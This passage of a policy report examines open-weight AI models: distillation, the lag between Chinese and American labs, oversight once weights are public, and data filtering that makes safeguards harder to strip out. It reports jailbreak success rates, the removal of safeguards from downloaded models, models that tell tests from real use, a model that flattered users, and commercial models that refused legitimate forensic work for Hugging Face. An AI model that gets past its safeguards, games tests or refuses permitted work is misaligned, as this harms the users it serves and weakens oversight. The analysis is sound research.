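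The Chinese government has much more power over Z.ai than any charter does, but so far it has used that power more visibly to control political content than to prevent misuse. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more open models, cites CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers ran the downloaded weights. When testers used common tricks to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

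China's government could also stop the publication of model weights. The Hindustan Times reported in July that the government was considering how to control foreigners' access to Chinese AI, possibly by restricting downloads. That would keep future weights from most foreign users, though the aim would be national advantage and not necessarily safety.

The members of r/LocalLLaMA also have norms, mostly about openness. The purists whom Lee and colleagues describe want developers to publish more, not to wait. A member who considers a model dangerous can criticise it or refuse to help with it, but cannot make anyone else stop. Smith and colleagues observe that creators and other contributors keep authority over an open model's design and release, so Alibaba, rather than the people who adapt Qwen, can delay the next version.

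### How much development happens in communities

Much of the fine-tuning, compression and software tool development in AI happens in open-source communities, but a fairly small number of companies pretrain the most capable models.

Post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, is harder to assess. In its description of its new model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and this ability developed faster than Z.ai had expected. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after publishing GLM-5.2.

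Anyone could have started from the same weights in June. Getting as far as Z.ai would have required a lot of chips, good collections of training tasks and people who knew how to use them. Most hobbyists have none of these, but a well-funded start-up might. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss further training of this kind, including the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, even if the rule had applied to Z.ai.

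## If the leading companies slowed down, would open developers slow down too?

Every estimate of the lag comes from a period when the leaders were moving about as fast as they could. If the leaders slowed down, the followers might keep their old speed and catch up, or they might slow down too, because they learn a great deal from the leaders. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the capabilities of Chinese models into homegrown ones, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, and ones that depend on the United States in some way. Only the homegrown ones would keep improving at the same rate through an American slowdown.

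Most of the evidence concerns Chinese companies. The question is easier to answer for volunteers, because they adapt the models these companies publish and would have only weaker ones to work with if the companies had nothing stronger to release.

### What followers get from leaders

In its December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who draft, riding close behind another rider to meet less wind and save energy. The companies draft in several ways.

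The best-documented way is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Distillation is often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Ai2 used the technique to develop Olmo 3. But the leading American companies' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs.

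In April, Toner (2026), one of the OpenAI directors who had removed Altman in 2023, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic had counted over 16 million interactions by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through more than 24,000 accounts. The next day, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, Anthropic had reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

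Distillation is useful to followers because the leaders have already done the work that takes a lot of computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model may make many failed attempts before it finds a good solution. A follower can collect the good solutions and train its own model on them.

Followers also copy methods, which they may learn from a leader's publications, from gossip among researchers, or from researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something works can be enough to make others put a lot of effort into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had revealed little about how it worked. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months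 of its release.

Waiting also makes training cheaper, because the newest datasets and training tasks soon fall in price. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical laboratory that waits a few months, gets the same results as an identical rival for a tenth of what the rival paid, and can spend the savings on something else.

Finally, a follower could steal the leader's weights. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, say that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already do this and that AI companies cannot currently stop them. A thief would get the whole model at once, so one theft could erase a lead that years of distillation had only reduced.

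### What distillation is worth

ChinaTalk relies most on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

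Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. A company that gave up half its computing power would lose only about three months of its lead, which is one reason ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down more safely than people assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, compared with about 11 months at IFP's rate.

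The 6.5-month estimate is less certain than the 13-month one. IFP based it on the few public experiments on distillation, mainly DeepSeek's. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the benefit depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Alibaba's models saved several times the pretraining computation on one set of science questions, but hundreds of times or more on a set of mathematics problems. Developers may also tune distilled models to popular tests, leaving the models worse at other tasks.

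The size of the model also matters. A version of R1 with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% on the science questions, compared with 71.5% for the original, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, says the result depends on both how many outputs the follower obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation therefore only partly offsets a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's rough guess is that it can make a follower's computing power go several times further, which would not cover a tenfold disadvantage.

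Other published figures are close to IFP's, but they are weaker support than they seem, because much of the evidence comes from one small group of researchers and from companies that would benefit from a crackdown. Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP in August, put the American lead at about eight months and said that stopping distillation could add another seven, a figure they took from an American industry estimate. Khan also told the Hindustan Times, which put the gap at three to six months, that it could almost double without distillation. Anthropic has claimed that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

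Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argues that the White House memo containing the April accusations is partly meant to keep access to AI aligned with American interests. Neither objection shows that the estimate is too high. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because followers also benefit from theft, cheaper data and news of new techniques.

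### Whether leaders can stop it

A leading company that could block distillation would weaken its followers without slowing its own work. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder. Both hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect customers who are trying to extract it. They have also moved to close a loophole that became known in August and let outsiders read the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

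These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically after training on these reconstructions.

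A model's programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each step, even if the reasoning stays hidden. A follower can save the steps and the finished code, run the tests to see which attempts worked, and train on those. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese companies have learned most from American models and are closest to the Americans. Programming skill also matters for hacking and for building better AI.

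The defences also cost money. The Hindustan Times reports that they might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. A company could protect a model completely from distillation by not selling it to anyone, but then the company would earn nothing from the model.

### A model of leaders and followers

Whether followers would slow down depends on how fast they could advance on their own. A simple model illustrates this. It is unpublished and untested, and all its numbers except the seven-month gap are guesses.

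The unit of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at its present speed. The leader advances at a rate g, which is 1 today. The follower advances at a rate *a* through its own work, plus an amount that it learns from the leader:

follower's pace = *a* + k × gap

A bigger gap gives the follower more to copy, and k measures how well it copies. The gap stops changing when both advance at the same pace, which happens when:

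gap = (g − *a*) ÷ k

Suppose *a* is 0.5, so the follower would go half as fast without the leader. If the gap is steady at 7 months, *k* must be 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.071 per month.

If the leader slows to 0.7, the gap shrinks towards 0.2 ÷ 0.071, or 2.8 months of progress, and the follower's pace eventually falls to 0.7 as well. But the follower's pace is still 1 when the leader's slowdown begins, and it takes almost ten months to fall halfway to 0.7. Over the first year, the leader loses 3.6 months of progress and the follower only about 1.2.

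If the leader slows to less than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes it. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level in just under ten months, then has nothing left to copy and continues at 0.5. Anthropic and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, have very different interests but agree that copying has limits. In July Anthropic wrote that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang told his AI researchers much the same and forbade them to distil other companies' models.

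The value of *a* is disputed. The table shows what happens for four values of *a* when the leader slows to 0.7, with k adjusted each time so that the gap is steady at 7 months before the slowdown.

| Follower's own pace (*a*) | k per month | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | Shrinks towards 4.9 months |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | Shrinks towards 2.8 months |
| 0.8 | 0.029 | Closes after about 38 months, and the follower takes the lead |
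| 1 | 0 | Closes after about 23 months, and the follower takes the lead |

All four rows fit a steady lag of seven months, so the lag alone cannot show which is right. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes published lags, which usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from forecasts of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. Such forecasts depend on assumptions about chips, talent and much else.

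IFP's estimate does not determine the value of *a* either, because it covers how far behind Chinese companies would be rather than how fast they would advance. If American companies blocked all distillation and the gap grew from 6.5 months to 13 over 13 months, Chinese companies would have advanced at half the American pace. If the gap took 26 months to grow that much, they would have advanced at three-quarters of the American pace.

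Amodei's rule is more cautious than most of the table. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. That is correct if *a* is 1, in which case a leader with a seven-month lead that slowed to 0.7 for two years would lose all of it. If *a* is 0.5, the leader would still be about three and a half months ahead and could continue at that speed indefinitely. Qian adds that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Without an answer, politicians can always demand a bigger lead before they agree to slow down.

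### Why followers might not slow down

There is a serious case that *a* is close to 1. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and Chinese companies have invented methods that others now use. Chan argued in testimony to a congressional committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Epoch AI tentatively offers another possible explanation for the steady lag, which is that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not changed much. If so, Chinese companies may have kept pace mainly because their computing power grew as fast as that of American companies, and it could keep growing if American companies slowed down.

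Some of the largest companies also seem to need distillation least. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil mainly because they lack data, while big technology companies have plenty from their other businesses. ByteDance's ban suggests that at least one rich company expects to manage without distillation. A company that gives it up may have a worse model this year but learn more about building a better one. Blocking distillation could have the same effect on other companies, raising *a*.

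If the leading companies slowed down, followers could still train on the messages they had already collected and apply methods that the leaders had published years earlier.

A pause could put a company further behind if AI can do AI research. 80,000 Hours points out that when OpenAI pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's models could do all the research, it might make several months of progress in that time. The example concerns Anthropic, but a Chinese company whose models reached that point would also speed up, whatever American companies were doing. Open weights would spread the advantage further, since any company with enough chips could run the same automated researchers. The model above treats *a* as constant, so it leaves out this effect.

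Some of these arguments have good replies. Epoch AI doubts that companies short of computing power innovate faster than those with plenty of it, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, particularly when the models are open.

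The autumn of 2026 was a rough test, since the leading companies restricted distillation while Chinese companies were also losing access to rented American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips, and DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences against distillation. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, though a recent change of method accounted for a little of the difference. Because both restrictions came at about the same time, nobody can yet tell how much each contributed. But the Chinese companies fell back so soon that it suggests they could not do as well alone.

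In late 2026, *a* therefore seems more likely to be well below 1 than close to it. This supports a moderate slowdown by the leading companies more than a complete stop, but *a* may not stay that low once AI does much of the research.

### Slower training and later release

Delaying the release of models affects followers differently from slowing down training, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot use. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical in which learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies hold every new model for six months longer before release, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between American and Chinese companies hardly changes.

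The model gives a similar result if the follower learns only from released models. If the leader trains at full speed but starts releasing each model three months later, the follower eventually settles seven months behind the newest released model, as before, but ten months behind the leader's newest internal model. Each of the follower's models arrives about three months later than it would have, but after that adjustment the follower advances at full speed again.

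Slower training shrinks the gap between the leader and the follower, but the follower also advances more slowly for as long as the slowdown lasts. Later release is therefore better for keeping an American lead, and slower training is better for slowing AI as a whole. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead by limiting training, but probably not all of it, and that it could also delay releases to protect the rest.

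Delaying a model's release does little to block the other ways open developers can follow the leading companies. A spy can steal the model before its release, and an employee who changes jobs knows about unpublished methods. A finished model also becomes more tempting to steal the longer it stays inside the company, because outsiders can't get it any other way.

### When one release is enough

Slowing the followers down delays the point at which one of them can publish a dangerous model. Once several of them can, any one of them can publish such a model even if all the others decide not to.

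The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. All of them may mean well, but each has to guess whether publication would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic person decides for the group. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that someone guesses too optimistically.

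If n developers each independently choose to publish with probability p, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten developers has a 5% probability of publishing a model, the probability that at least one does is 40%. If the same ten face a similar decision for four generations of models, the probability that someone publishes at least once is 87%.

Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same test results, and most of the relevant companies answer to the Chinese government. Suppose the government forbids publication half the time, and otherwise each of the ten developers has a 10% chance of publishing. Each still publishes 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one does falls to about 33%, from 40% if they decided independently. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be 5%. A government that can bind all the developers therefore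 helps more than ten separate promises would.

Companies can also influence each other towards openness. After DeepSeek published R1, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason. The 5% estimate of each developer's chance of publishing may also be far too low. Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at exploiting software flaws and published it anyway, after two weeks. If ten developers each have a 50% chance of publishing, at least one almost certainly will, unless their decisions are almost perfectly correlated.

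The number of developers, n, needs to be estimated as carefully as the probability. It includes only those who have a sufficiently capable model, which excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes at home. For the most advanced capabilities, n may be zero among the companies willing to publish weights, and it would stay at zero longer if those companies slowed down when the leaders did.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to each other and defer to the group instead of acting on their own judgement. Connor Leahy did roughly that when he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, but Gokaslan and Cohen published their own copy two months later.

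Releasing an open-weight model also helps other followers catch up. They can run it on their own machines and distil from it as much as they like. Nobody can stop them by blocking an account, and they can see the model's full reasoning.

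## What can oversight still do once a model's weights are public?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate what a developer gives up when it publishes weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people went on to download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model has a similar fault, OpenAI can publish a better one, but it cannot delete the existing copies or make anyone replace them.

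A company that sells access to a closed model can also check who its customers are, screen their requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A developer can do none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy of its model. People can also remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models altered in this way.

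Governments lose the same powers. In June 2026, one letter to Anthropic was enough to take Fable 5 off the market worldwide. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, and once people had downloaded it, a government could not have recalled it by writing to Zhipu.

### Testing and staged release

Because nobody can withdraw published weights, testing before release matters more than it does for a closed model, and it also has to cover what other people could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks and measured how dangerous it became. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, and according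 to Özcan and colleagues, neither presented a comparable evaluation.

Even a careful test can miss problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that people may later find ways to make a model do more than its developer could. A developer can catch some of these problems by giving customers access in stages and watching how they use the model. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). But a trial period protects the public only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and where the law does not require testing, the developer alone makes that decision.

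### Hosts, platforms and liability

Most users of K3 probably rely on a hosting company, which can ask for identification, monitor use and refuse service, just as the developer of a closed model can. Rules for hosts could therefore restore a good deal of oversight over the largest open-weight models, as long as those models stay too big to run at home.

A customer refused by one host can try another, perhaps in a country that doesn't regulate hosts, and a well-funded attacker can rent chips and run the model privately. Rules for hosts would therefore mostly stop people with little money or skill. That would still help, since these people gain the most from an open release.

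Platforms that distribute weights can take a model down, as Hugging Face did with the one trained on 4chan posts, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify which of their many models break the rules. Researchers have developed methods for using a model's weights to work out which earlier model it descends from. A platform could use these methods to find altered copies of a model it has banned.

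The law can also punish people who misuse a model, whoever made it. Investigators have less evidence than with a closed model, because no company holds a record of what the suspect asked. Making the developer pay for harm is also difficult when several people in different countries may have modified the model before the harm occurred. Licences add little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes.

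Commey makes an economic case for liability. A company that publishes weights can win users and undercut its competitors, while other people suffer the harm from any misuse. If the company had to pay for some of that harm, it would have a reason to test more thoroughly or delay the release. Liability would do much less to deter a volunteer with no assets.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

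Most safeguards involve training a finished model to refuse certain requests or trying to make it forget what it knows. Neither lasts long once other people can retrain the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning dangerous material. They used a list of suspicious terms to remove about 8% of the documents from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models knew much less about a set of biology topics that researchers use as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and their other abilities did not suffer. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood.

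The *Deep Ignorance* safeguard is a large improvement on a very weak starting point. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could reverse it for less than $100. They ran a similar experiment on models that learn from proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Restoring the lost ability cost about $80 for the largest model.

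Data may be a bigger obstacle to an attacker than computing power. The fairly harmless dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, along with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and they expect dangerous data to be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood a combination of attacks.

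Later work has made filtering more precise and harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

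In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with adjustments, made at regular intervals during pretraining, that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. But that was still only about two million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the pretraining text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that keep each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can remove. The developer could publish a model without its virology module and let approved researchers use the complete version. Amodei has called this work promising. Roland and colleagues tested the method only against an attacker with a small amount of data, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the missing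 ability.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. If the methods keep improving as models get larger, they could become a real barrier for models like K3, but nobody has shown this.

These methods are also least useful against hacking, the dangerous skill that worried governments most in 2026. Filtering works best on specialised factual knowledge, such as virology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to training after pretraining, which a filter on pretraining data would not affect.

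### Marginal risk

Whether publishing a model makes the world more dangerous depends on what people can do without it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 for measuring an open model's risk against that of its substitutes. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 would-be fraudsters can write a convincing letter in a foreign language with existing tools, and that 45 could with a new model. The marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds, comes from the extra five.

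What oversight can still do once a model's weights are public depends partly on the model's capabilities. Another model that can write spam adds little risk because many existing models can already do it, but the first open model that could guide an amateur through a difficult and dangerous laboratory procedure would add a great deal.

Marginal risk also depends on the date. GPT-2's full weights would have given people something new in February 2019, but much less by November, after Gokaslan and Cohen had published their copy. Marginal risk can fall further as defences improve, or rise after release if people find better ways to modify the model or connect it to more powerful tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends setting conditions that would trigger a new evaluation. It adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing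 tools.

A developer can understate a model's risk, even unintentionally, by comparing it only with the latest model on the market. Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss for this, calling the comparison a moving target. If each of ten successive models is 5% more dangerous than the one before, every release seems to add little risk, yet the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model that came before all ten. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with what people could do in a fixed year.

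### Who has to wait

The result of Kapoor's comparison depends on who wants to use the model, because some people can find a substitute much more easily than others. Commey built this difference into a mathematical model of a company deciding whether to publish its weights. Capable attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, have fewer options. Withholding the model may therefore delay defenders more than the attackers the company is worried about.

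In Commey's main example, capable attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, which gives 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 for defenders. The probability that someone is still waiting after *t* years is:

probability of still waiting = exp(−rate × *t*)

After one year, 39% of capable attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute for the model. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it would add, on average, 39% of its capability to a capable attacker and 50% to a defender. Opportunists, who have little skill or money, would gain nearly all of its capability because they would otherwise have no substitute.

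Commey assumed these rates and did not measure them, and other rates can reverse the result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication would add 0.82 to attackers and only 0.22 to defenders.

A larger gain for defenders also doesn't settle whether to publish, because opportunists could do enough harm to outweigh it. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions about these and other effects, and each policy came out best under some combinations.

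| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed and control access | 18.3% | Opportunists do severe harm, and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes |
| Give chosen defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% | Opportunists do considerable harm, but defenders still benefit from wide access |
| Publish at once with safeguards | 43.6% | Opportunists do moderate harm, and capable attackers find substitutes quickly |
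| Publish at once with few safeguards | 6.8% | Opportunists do very little harm |

These shares depend on the range of assumptions Commey tested, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of combinations with a wider range and in only 7.7% with a narrower one. Safeguards do well in the table, even though capable attackers can remove them, because Commey assumes that safeguards deter many opportunists.

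The model's simplifying assumption that each group searches for a substitute independently matters a lot in 2026, because when a company like Z.ai publishes a comparable AI model, attackers, defenders and opportunists all get it on the same day. Open models are only some months behind closed ones, so a company that withholds its model may delay everyone, including the opportunists, by less than a year. The main benefit of withholding it is then whatever defenders can do in that time.

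### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

In July 2026 many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. They claimed that these models make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month gave the claim some support. Hugging Face used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 records of the attack and find out what OpenAI's agents had done. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but they refused to process real attack commands, apparently because the investigators' requests resembled an attacker's. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sharing the evidence with outside companies.

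Open weights helped there, although Commey points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison. Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep an approved model of their own for work that commercial models refuse. It did not conclude that commercial providers should drop their safeguards. A provider could also solve the same problem without public weights by arranging emergency access for investigators it has already vetted.

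Amodei doubts that access helps defenders in every field. He wrote on Anthropic's website that the opposite seems at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

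The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of defence. A software company that finds a flaw can write a fix once and send it to every customer, and a capable model speeds up both finding and fixing flaws. A model might also speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of others. The letter's claim is therefore more convincing for software than for biology. Even in software, a fix protects only those who install it, and hospitals and power companies can be slow to do so.

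### Making use of the lag

If a closed model gains a dangerous skill some months before any open model does, its developer can let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic's partners could look for flaws before a similar open model made it possible for attackers to find them.

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies for reports of software flaws found with AI. It checks the reports, ranks them by urgency and passes them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. This addresses a likely bottleneck, since a model can report flaws faster than people can verify and fix them. The White House said the work had begun but gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were being fixed.

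Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much time defenders need. A head start succeeds if a defender puts protection in place before the public release and before a capable attacker finds a substitute:

probability of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × *t*))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *t* is the head start in years. In Commey's main example, μ is 2.5, so protection takes almost five months on average, and λ is 0.95. The table applies the formula to the two weeks that Z.ai gave its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3, and to lags of four and seven months. The second column uses the defenders' rate from Commey's example, the third uses a faster rate and the fourth a slower one.

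| Head start | Protection takes about 5 months | Protection takes about 2½ months | Protection takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| 4 months | 50% | 72% | 13% |
| 7 months | 63% | 81% | 20% |

The rates are assumptions, so the comparisons are more meaningful than the percentages. Defenders who work twice as fast gain more from a four-month head start than the original defenders gain from seven months. Spending money on testing and installing fixes could therefore do more good than delaying release by another few months. A two-week head start is too short for most defenders, though a partner with a fix almost ready might finish in that time.

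The last column is closer to Amodei's example from biology, where even seven months would seldom be enough to prepare a defence against a particular virus. Protecting likely targets and controlling essential materials looks more promising. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist suppliers, and stronger security standards for power grids and nuclear facilities. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing which model the customer used or whether its weights were public. Governments can also introduce these measures before anyone builds the dangerous model, so the measures need not depend on the lag.

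## How do laws treat open models, and who bears the burden?

Governments differ on whether developers who publish their models' weights should have the same duties as those who keep them private. The European Union spares open developers some paperwork unless their models are very powerful. California and New York regulate the largest companies, whether or not their models are open. China mainly regulates services offered to its own public. In August 2026, the White House left open models out of its voluntary tests.

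### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. A home graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would take about 32 years to reach that threshold, so these duties hardly affect anyone who trains models from scratch at home.

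Article 53, in the European Commission's current text, gives developers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build products with it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't need to appoint a representative there.

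To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer cannot charge for it. Uploading a model to an open repository does not in itself count as charging, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The MIT licence that Z.ai uses should qualify. Meta's Llama licence probably does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and such limits are not allowed under the Commission's guidelines.

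A developer loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, open or closed, poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

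A weaker model can be above the compute threshold while a stronger one is below it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a much stronger model published almost two years later, is 3% below it by Epoch's estimate, though no outside estimate is accurate enough to show which side V4-Pro is on.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. A Chinese company with no offices or customers in Europe may not worry much about the fines, but a European company that wants to use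 its model might.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act puts most of these duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a programmer in Lyon fine-tunes Ai2's OLMo 2 13B, which took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Her threshold is a third of that, or about 1.5 × 10²³. A common approximation for training a model of this type is:

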